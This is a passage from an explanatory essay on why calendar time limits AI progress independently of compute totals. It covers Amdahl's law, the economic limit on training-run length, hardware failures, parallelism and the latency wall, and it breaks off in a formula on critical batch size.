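# Time limits on AI progress that compute totals leave out

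## What does a compute total leave out?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of when it will arrive rest on one quantity, how much computation developers can afford to buy for training. Some researchers object that several steps also take calendar time, which more computer chips cannot fully eliminate. A large model takes weeks or months to train. Researchers wait for one experiment to finish before they design the next, new systems go through testing, and companies need time to learn how to use them. If these waits are long, two developers with the same amount of computation could reach the same point years apart.

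The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encounter the definition imagine too small a change. To show the size he had in mind, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the two world wars.

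That definition describes effects and leaves open what kind of system would produce them, so a forecaster needs something easier to count. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast became the best known of its kind, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her stand-in was the computation needed to train a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work everywhere.

A training run produces such a model. Computers repeatedly pass data through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the developer ends the run. The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data (2025), in *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language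 model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP.

### How a compute-based forecast works

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) set the pattern for later forecasts. The research group Epoch AI splits her method into two questions, which are how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods and when somebody will be able to afford that much. For the first, she used several rough guesses, some based on the computation a human brain performs. For the second, she extended trends in spending, the price of computation and the quality of algorithms.

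Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters account for this by counting effective compute, which Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines as software quality multiplied by physical compute. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten.

The date then depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. If transformative AI needs 10^30 effective FLOP and the largest run so far used 10^26, effective compute must grow by a factor of 10,000. That takes four years at tenfold growth a year. At 3.6 times a year, the rate the early forecasts assumed according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, it takes about seven years.

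Calendar time enters this calculation only as the date when a trend line crosses a threshold. Cotra and Davidson both left the length of training runs out of their growth estimates. Davidson also lists as a limitation that his framework ignores lags between developing and deploying AI systems, among other delays.

### The compute identity

Duration does appear in the compute total itself, as one of four factors:

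compute total = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak. It also reports that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform close to 10^15 FLOP per second and that leading training runs usually last two to four months.

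A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for three months (about 7.8 million seconds) performs 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or roughly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 33,333 chips at the same utilization takes nine months to reach the same total. If both runs start on January 1, the first finishes at the end of March and the second at the end of September, half a year later.

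For some purposes the difference is unimportant. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Both runs used about thirty times that much, and a regulator who cares about what the finished model can do has little reason to ask how many months it took. The usual ways of recording compute also omit duration. In a worked example, Epoch AI's *Estimation* converts the roughly 2,500 "V100-days" (a V100 is a type of chip) that OpenAI reported for training an image model into 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The same total could come from 2,500 chips running for one day or 25 chips running for a hundred days. The other common method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and by six, with no term for time.

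Half a year matters more when other work has to wait for the model. Suppose a developer trains four generations of models, each starting from the finished model before it. The four runs take a year on the large cluster and three years on the small one, but the compute total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP either way.

The arithmetic also gives the same total for 100,000 chips running for three months, 9 million chips for one day, and 216 million chips for one hour. The last two cases are absurd because utilization would not stay at 40%, as the calculation assumes. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, distinguish two causes. If the connections cannot carry enough data per second, utilization falls slowly as the cluster grows, and extra chips still shorten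 the run. If the cause is latency, the delay before a result or signal arrives, doubling the cluster halves utilization, so the run finishes no sooner.

### Work that can run side by side and work that must wait

Computer scientists distinguish a computation's work, the total number of operations, from its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. A compute total measures the work but leaves out the depth, which limits how quickly the computation can finish.

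Twelve experiments that each need 1,000 chips for a month use the same total compute whether they run at once or in sequence. If none depends on another, a laboratory with 12,000 chips can finish all twelve in a month. If each uses the result of the last, they take a year, and 11,000 of the chips sit idle unless someone finds a way to spread a single experiment across them.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, applies the same idea to research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell argues that if a robot factory put any number of today's engineers to work on raising its productivity, that productivity would not double within ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

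Amdahl's law turns this into a formula. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, but it applies to any task of which only a part gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, s is the factor by which that part speeds up, and S is the speed-up of the whole. To derive the formula, let the original duration be 1. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p / s, so the new duration is (1 − p) + p / s.

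Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend seven on reading, coding and analysis and three waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI tools make the seven weeks of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.7 weeks and the cycle takes 3.7, so the cycle is 2.7 times as fast. If the tools made the work a hundred times faster, the cycle would still take 3.07 weeks. Even infinitely fast tools would leave the three weeks of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 / 3, or about 3.3. Once the work is ten times faster, waiting has grown from 30% to 81% of the cycle, and shortening the experiment helps far more than improving the coding tools.

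Writers on AI often use Amdahl's law, usually with illustrative shares. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address 30% of what holds back commercial aviation and concludes that the industry could go about 1.4 times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, works through a case in which an AI system writes designs 20 times faster. If writing took 20% of the original time, the whole project goes only 1.235 times as fast. The paper warns that this 20% is not an estimate for real projects and that real workflows are not serial. The formula is sound, but it gives a real ceiling only after someone has measured the share of the work that AI speeds up.

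Amdahl's law also assumes that p, the share of work that can be done in parallel, is fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between serial and parallel work among the assumptions that modern computer systems no longer meet. A research team can change the division too, for instance by running ten experiments at once instead of running one and then thinking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) brings in Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which holds that people who get more processors often take on a larger problem and spend the same time on it. A laboratory with more compute may likewise learn more from each experiment, even if each still takes three weeks.

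Plentiful work of one kind can also partly make up for scarce work of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI does a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. With unlimited AI labor, research capacity can rise to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could produce alone, where σ measures how well one task substitutes for another. If tasks cannot substitute at all, σ is 0 and the ceiling is the one given by Amdahl's law, which is 3.3 when AI does 70% of the tasks. With the same 70% share and a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is about 11. Estimates of how much waiting limits research therefore depend partly on σ.

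### The argument in premises

The case that time limits AI progress separately from compute has this form:

1. Progress toward transformative AI needs some steps that depend on the results of earlier steps.
2. Each of these steps has a minimum duration.
3. More chips do not shorten that minimum.
4. Therefore calendar time has a floor that the compute total does not show.

The conclusion follows, but it is weak by itself because the floor depends on how long each step takes. Ten dependent steps of at least six weeks each take at least sixty weeks, while ten steps of at least an hour each could take as little as ten hours. The floor also depends on the state of technology. Trammell does not claim a hard physical limit, and research may produce better tools that let the same factory rebuild itself much faster. Progress could also speed up without any change in the minimum time per step if the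 steps get bigger.

Four kinds of limit fit this form, and people who doubt them do not all doubt the same premise.

For training runs, the dispute is over whether more chips can shorten the run (premise 3). Training has sequential steps, because each update of the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, and within an update the data passes through the network's layers in order. Each step also takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip, however small the matrices. But developers may be able to replace sequential steps with parallel work, by processing more data before each update or by building models with fewer and wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this could be quite difficult.

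It is unclear how many steps in research cycles depend on earlier ones (premise 1). Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times faster than a human, which makes 900 times as much thinking. The researchers expected that the compute and time needed for experiments would still hold progress back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about how long it takes to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. But five interviews are not many, and a team with more chips can avoid some of the waiting by testing several guesses at once. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also shorten the chain of dependent steps. Trammell thinks the limit could be important but writes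 that researchers have barely studied its size.

Critics can ask whether testing and feedback must take as long as they usually do (premise 2). Duraisamy gives the example of a drug that an AI system designs in hours but that then needs years of synthesis and trials in animals and people. Some of that time is biologically necessary, since a side effect that appears after twelve months cannot show up in a six-month trial. Procedures that people could change also add to the time. Duraisamy expects robotic laboratories and digital simulations to shorten some of the timescales.

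Whether more compute speeds up organizational learning depends on who does the learning. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists the years it takes to train a scientist to independence, slow hiring, visa delays and the months it takes to find someone willing to review a paper. More chips don't shorten these delays as long as the workers are human. If AI systems do the work, more chips mean more workers, and premise 3 comes into question. Trammell notes that new copies of a model can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he expects that number to remain finite.

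### Maximum useful and minimum possible duration

Two limits on the length of a training run are easy to confuse because both are given in hours or months and both are called time limits.

Economics limits how long a training run is useful. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that a developer who waits can buy better chips and use better algorithms, so a run that goes on too long achieves less than one that started later and finished on the same day. Epoch AI has since put the limit at about nine months. A three-year run is physically possible but would be a poor use of money.

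The minimum possible duration is the shortest time in which a run could finish with unlimited chips. The formula in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper gives a rough estimate. A model with 400 billion parameters and 100 layers, trained on 8 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, needs two million updates. Each update involves at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence. At nine microseconds each, including communication between chips, an update takes 3.6 milliseconds and the whole run takes two hours. No developer could come near that today, because moving data between chips slows a cluster down long before this limit applies. Still, present runs usually take two to four months, so far above the minimum that their length is mostly a choice about how many chips to use.

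Only the minimum training time supports the argument in premises. A developer can stay within the maximum by using more chips. For example, a run that would take nine months on 33,333 chips takes three on 100,000. The claim that "runs longer than nine months are not worthwhile" gives developers a reason to train faster, but it doesn't imply that a frontier model takes nine months to train. The minimum grows as models get larger, because they need more updates and usually more layers. If it ever exceeds the longest time a developer is willing to wait, no number of chips will get the model finished in time. Forecasters call that point the latency wall.

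## How long can a training run usefully last?

The economic limit on the length of a training run comes from a 2022 model by Sevilla and colleagues. The model gives the maximum time a run is worth continuing, and a run can be much shorter.

### Deriving the limit

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and needs a finished model by date T. It buys its chips on the day the run starts, date S, and uses them until the deadline. Let H(S) be the price-performance of chips on that day, meaning the FLOP per year that one dollar of hardware can perform. Each dollar then yields

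F = H(S) × (T − S)

An early start gives a long run on poor chips and a late start gives a short run on good ones. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, so that H(S) = H₀e^(gS), the effect of starting slightly later is

dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from waiting, since better chips raise the yield of the whole remaining run. The second term is the loss from shortening the run. The gain is larger while the remaining time is longer than 1/g, so the developer should wait until it falls to 1/g and then start. The best length is therefore 1/g, whatever the deadline, the budget or the present quality of chips.

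In 2022 the price-performance of AI chips was doubling every 2.46 years, which makes g equal to ln 2 / 2.46, or 0.281, and the best length 3.6 years. Suppose a dollar of chips bought five years before the deadline performs one unit of computation a year. Starting the run then yields 5 units by the deadline. Starting 3.6 years before it yields 5.3 units, two years before yields 4.6 and one year before yields 3.1.

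A developer loses little by missing the ideal run length by a few months. A run of length L achieves gL × e^(1 − gL) of the best possible yield, so a run of half the ideal length achieves 82% and a run of twice the ideal length achieves 74%.

### Better algorithms, bigger budgets and new chips

Algorithms also improve while a developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues used Hernandez and Brown's 2020 finding that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a growth rate of 0.541 per year. Adding this to the earlier rate of 0.281 reduces the best length for a training run to 1 / (0.281 + 0.541), or 1.2 years.

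Budgets were growing faster than hardware or algorithms were improving. The computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 per year. Better chips accounted for only 0.281 of that, and spending for the remaining 1.03. A developer that expects to have much more money next year has a strong reason to wait, so hardware and budgets together limit a useful run to 1 / 1.31 years, or 9.1 months. Including algorithms shortens the limit to 6.5 months.

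These two figures assume that the developer buys all its chips at the start. It could instead save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's state, and continue the run on a cluster that includes newer chips. Money that arrives next year can then go into next year's chips whether or not the run has already begun, so a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay. In the derivative the budget's growth rate, g_I, appears once as a gain from waiting and once as an equal loss:

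[(g_H + g_I)(T − S) − 1] − g_I(T − S) = g_H(T − S) − 1

Here g_H is the growth rate of price-performance. The limit goes back to 3.6 years.

In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case in which new chips join the run but the algorithms stay as they were at the start. With g_S for the growth rate of algorithms, L for the length of the run and G for g_H + g_I, the best length satisfies

g_H × L × (1 + g_S / G) + (g_S × g_I / G²) × (e^(GL) − 1) = 1

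This has no algebraic solution, but with the 2022 rates L comes to 10.2 months. Budgets matter again because every chip added later has to run the old algorithms, and a fast-growing budget adds many chips late in the run.

### The 2025 update

Sevilla and colleagues called the rate of algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model, partly because their figure came from image recognition. Epoch AI redid the calculation in 2025 with algorithms improving 3 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times. The logarithm converts a yearly factor into a continuous rate:

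L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval for how long a training run can usefully last is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve, which could be anywhere between 2 and 6 times a year. The formula gives 12 months at the slowest rate and just under 6 months at the fastest.

Epoch AI left rising budgets out of this update because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. The case added in 2026 suggests that this omission makes the estimated limit somewhat too long. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025), the hardware behind the largest runs would have supplied 3.2 times as much computation each year as the year before, even if runs had stayed the same length. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, that implies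 budgets growing about 2.4 times a year. The table applies the formulas to both sets of rates.

| What improves over time | Can new chips join the run? | 2022 rates | Newer rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months | 10.3 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
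| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |

In this model, the limit shrinks if AI speeds up software research, because the algorithms used in a long run go out of date before it ends. Doubling the exponential rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x to 9x a year, gives a limit of 1 / (2.20 + 0.30) years, or about 4.8 months. If algorithms improved about 40x a year, the limit would be three months, and a software intelligence explosion could push it lower.

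There are signs that 3 times a year is already out of date. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase, which the models had not seen in training. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. But bigger training runs also lower perplexity, so this sevenfold speedup cannot be used in the formula as the rate of algorithmic progress. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, part of the jump is a one-time catch-up.

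### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI measured the trend in 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it appeared. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate the longest runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

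The individual models make the trend look less steady. Epoch AI lists 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 and 64 days for Google's PaLM in 2022. After that the largest models stay close to three months:

- GPT-4 (March 2023): 95 days
- Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023): 100 days
- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024): 89 days
- xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025): 90 days

If run length had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have trained for about six months. It trained for less time than that, but still used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4.

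Some runs lasted longer, but they were smaller. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days in 2023, using less than a fifth of GPT-4's computation. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, trained for 133 days with less than 1% of Grok 3's computation. Developers with few chips apparently accept longer runs.

Reports on other recent models give shorter times. The Allen Institute for AI needed about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to train the largest version of its 2025 model Olmo 3, according to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In January 2026 the American startup Arcee released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for any one token, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues,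 2026). Its pretraining took 33 days.

Arcee hurried for a reason similar to the one in the model. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* that the company could have used Nvidia's previous generation of chips but would probably have needed two to three months, and "by that point, we're in a completely new generation ...". He worried that competitors would have moved on, which the model leaves out.

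Only outside estimates of training time exist for the largest models of 2026. gw estimates that such runs take three to four months, and infers a gap of five to six months between OpenAI's two big base models of the year. If run length had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, the largest runs would now last more than seven months. The estimates are rough, but they fit the pattern since 2023, in which runs stopped getting longer well before they reached the limit.

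### What hardware failures cost

A long run on many chips will suffer breakdowns, and because training usually keeps all the chips in step, one broken chip can stop the whole job. The best public record of how bad this can be is the logbook that Meta released with its 2022 language model OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook as showing that engineers could not keep the run going for more than one or two days at a time.

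Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced engineers to restart training manually at least 35 times in two months. Each time, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines and estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times. Several times, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, rose sharply, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller updates. They also tried a different optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into updates, but learning soon stalled and they switched back.

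The OPT-175B training run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. The web page *OPT-175B* divides the total computation by the speed of the chips and concludes that they were productive 52% to 59% of the time. Epoch AI's list gives a training time of 33 days, which is roughly the productive time. A duration calculated from computation can therefore be much shorter than the wall-clock time.

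Two years later Meta did far better with Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* quotes Meta as saying engineers had to make major interventions only three times and training was effective more than 90% of the time.

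The time lost depends on how often the system saves a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If a checkpoint costs c seconds, the interval between checkpoints is t and the cluster fails at rate f, the share of time lost is

c / t + f × t / 2

The share of training time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work after failures is smallest when the time between checkpoints is t = √(2c / f), where c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and f is the cluster's failure rate. For Llama 3.1, with c at 2.5 seconds, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss is about 2.1%. The loss grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip and the same checkpoint time would lose about 5%. Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size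 of training runs, especially if developers save checkpoints in the memory of other chips, which is faster than writing them to storage.

Losing a steady share of training time lowers the compute total but leaves the best length at 1/g, because it reduces the yield of every possible run by the same proportion. Disasters that force the developer to scrap the run do shorten the best length. If they happen at a rate of h per year and a scrapped run is worth nothing, the best length becomes 1 / (g + h). One disaster for every two years of training would cut the best length from 8.6 months to 6.3.

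### Do developers behave as the model assumes?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), from a mentorship program that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students, tests the model on past training runs. Its dataset shrank from 746 runs to 95, mostly because the other records gave no duration.

The longest run in the sample took six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months with the figures of the time) but none of the others. The model's assumptions about how developers choose fit the data less well. Runs used chips that were 2.54 years old on average, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. The model also predicts that longer runs use worse chips, because their developers bought them earlier, but the data showed that pattern only in 2016, which had four data points. Longer runs got much more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so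 most developers could have gained by training for longer. The post reports more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how researchers chose the length of past runs.

That finding is convincing evidence about behavior but weaker evidence against the limit itself. When runs last days or weeks and the limit is many months, the model also predicts that longer runs yield more per dollar. In addition, the calculation charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, even if the developer kept using them for years, which makes long runs look more economical than they are. The post repeated the tests on runs above 10^20 FLOP and got nearly the same results, but GPT-4 used 200,000 times that much. The sample therefore provides little evidence about companies at the frontier, and the post itself considers the limits plausible. Sevilla and colleagues had examined training durations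 too and found them fairly close to what the model recommends.

Its criticism of the cost assumption is more serious. Companies reuse their chips after a run, or rent chips by the hour. A developer who pays only for the hours it uses does best by waiting until just before the deadline and then renting an enormous cluster for a very short time. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to runs that need only a small part of the rental market. The largest runs would need too many chips to be done this way. Where the criticism applies, runs should be shorter than the model recommends, so the model's limit is still an upper bound.

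Developers also rarely have a fixed deadline. According to the post, people from EleutherAI, an open research collective, said that hardware and software progress is too hard to predict for researchers to plan around it. Sevilla and colleagues reply that no deadline is needed, because many laboratories start runs at different times, and the one that releases the largest model in any given quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the best length. This argument would be strong only if laboratories had equal budgets and yield fell sharply on either side of the best length. A run of half the best length yields only 18% less, so a company with a somewhat bigger budget can ignore the best length and still lead. A three-year run is a much greater competitive disadvantage than a three-month one.

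Another objection is that a developer could keep upgrading a run, installing new algorithms as well as new chips. Developers already resume from checkpoints after crashes, and if changing methods were equally easy, an old run would never become obsolete. The cost of waiting would not disappear, though. Suppose every algorithmic improvement applied from the day of its discovery, with no loss of earlier progress. The best length would then be

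L = ln(1 + g_S / g_H) / g_S

With the newer rates, the longest useful training run is 1.4 years, about twice the standard estimate. The developer still gains by waiting for better chips, and gives up less by waiting than before because most of the useful work happens late in the run, when the algorithms are best.

Perfect upgrades are unrealistic. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that new chips differ in memory, number formats and connections, so the best shape for a model changes with them. The commenter cited OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it for 296 days, the longest run on Epoch AI's list, and kept changing the design along the way. OpenAI then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design, and it needed only 20% as much training to beat the original in 98% of games. OpenAI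 could have reached the same level with much less training if it had known the final design at the start, but it worked out that design during the long run. Long upgradeable runs may therefore be a reasonable way to do research even where they are a wasteful way to train a model.

### Compute growth without longer runs

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* lists three ways developers have increased training computation: longer runs, more chips and better chips. Only run length has a limit of the kind derived here. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, although its rates for the years since 2020 suggest closer to a quarter. In those later years, training computation for the largest models grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, and would have grown by a factor of 3.2 if every run had lasted equally long.

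A thousandfold increase takes 4.4 years at the first rate and 5.9 years at the second. A forecaster who extends the past trend in compute totals without checking what drove it could therefore expect that increase a year and a half too early.

Developers can make up for the difference by adding chips faster, either by building larger clusters or by spreading one run over several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. This can work for a while. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, training computation grew more than fourfold a year without the run getting longer. But it requires an ever larger share of the world's chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If the largest runs could grow no faster than that, a thousandfold increase would take seven and a half years.

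A company can also move chips from other work to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that laboratories could keep training computation growing fivefold each year for another year or two this way, even if the time needed to build data centers slows the growth of their total stock of chips. This would leave fewer chips for experiments, which might slow progress in algorithms.

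Once training runs stop getting longer, total compute can grow only through more computation per second. Better chips provide some of that increase, and the rest must come from training the same model on more chips in parallel, which helps only until the run reaches the latency wall.

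## Can more chips always make a training run shorter?

No, but the shortest possible training run for a model of today's size would take only hours. Updates to a model's parameters must happen one after another, so more chips shorten a run only if they make each update faster or let each update do more, so that fewer are needed. Pretraining is still far from both limits. A later stage, in which the model learns by attempting long tasks, is much closer to a separate limit.

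### Splitting a run across chips

Each update starts with a forward pass, which goes through the network's layers in order to predict the next token at each position in a batch of text. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters before the next batch begins.

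Epoch AI distinguishes four ways to divide this work:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups share their gradients once per update.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass their results along as on an assembly line.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so that several chips work on one multiplication. They have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.
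- Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative subnetworks, or experts. The model sends each token to a few experts, and different chips hold different ones.

Large runs combine these methods because the overhead of moving data rises with the degree of each method, while the number of chips is the product of the degrees. The Falcon-180B training run used 64 copies of the model, with each copy split into 8 pipeline stages and each stage split across 8 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

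When a model's layers are split across chips in a pipeline, the chips that hold the last layers are idle until the first results reach them. Developers reduce this waiting by cutting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. With N stages and m pieces, the chips in a simple pipeline are idle for a share (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m) of the time. For eight stages, that is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64. Newer schedules can remove all of this idle time by filling the gaps with calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

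None of these methods lets two successive updates run at once. If the chips calculated both gradients from the same starting parameters and combined them, the result would be one update with a batch twice as large.

### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, each matrix multiplication takes about nine microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this figure to calculate the largest model a developer could train in a fixed time.

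Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind language model, a given amount of computation produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore trains on 20N tokens, which takes 20N / B updates with B tokens in each batch. For the run to finish within a time t_train, each update can take at most t_train × B / (20N).

An update also cannot be faster than its longest chain of steps. Each layer has at least two multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. With n_layer layers and a minimum of t_latency per multiplication, the run is possible only if

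4 × n_layer × t_latency ≤ t_train × B / (20N)

Solving for the size of the model gives

N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

Epoch AI sets the values in the formula to 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months. The largest possible model then has about 400 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, or roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP at this size. Adding chips could not complete a larger run in three months unless something else in the formula also changed.

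The same formula gives the minimum time for a model of any size:

t_min = 80 × N × n_layer × t_latency / B

For a model with one trillion parameters, 120 layers and the same batch size, this comes to 21,600 seconds, or six hours. The calculation assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Nobody trains such a model in six hours because it would take far too many chips. The run needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 40% of an H100's peak speed, about 39,000 chips could finish the run in three months. Finishing in six hours would take 14 million, even if utilization stayed at 40%.

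The minimum training time grows with the size of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect batch sizes and the number of layers to increase at about the same rate as models grow. If so, their effects on the minimum cancel out, and it rises in proportion to the number of parameters, which grows as the square root of the computation. A hundred times as much computation would then make the minimum ten times as long. Raising it from six hours to three months would take about 130,000 times as much computation, which is seven and a half years of growth at 4.8 times a year.

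Faster connections would raise this limit quadratically, so cutting latency to a tenth would allow a hundred times as much computation. But latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that anything like present technology could cut latency about tenfold at most.

Developers could also train the model on fewer tokens, which would leave it less capable than it could be, or build it with fewer layers. Epoch AI found surprisingly little research on how much performance a model loses by having fewer layers. Larger batches seem the most promising way around the limit on training speed.

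### Where extra chips start to go to waste

Large clusters start to lose time moving data long before latency matters. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes d³ of these operations but moves only 3d² numbers. At one byte per number, the chip therefore has to wait for data when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. When a developer spreads the same training run over more chips, each chip gets smaller pieces and has to exchange results with others more often.

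Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs and set the limit on their size at the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, that limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia increased the speed of its chips more than the speed of their connections.

Beyond this point, utilization falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the cluster's size. In the cube-root case, a developer who uses eight times as many chips gets half the utilization and finishes four times as fast.

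The budget may run out before extra chips stop shortening the run. At 40% utilization, a three-month run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP takes more than six million H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that renting enough H100s for a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

### How large a batch can be

The wall and the data-movement limit both depend on the batch size. A larger batch means fewer updates and gives each chip more work per update. Developers cannot increase the batch size forever because a gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. A larger sample makes the estimate less noisy, but once it is accurate enough, more text adds little.

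Researchers call the point where this happens the critical batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes it as the largest batch for which doubling the batch still almost halves the number of updates. An approximation from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), a study from OpenAI, shows why the gains fade. If b is the batch size, the progress from one update is

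ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise / b)

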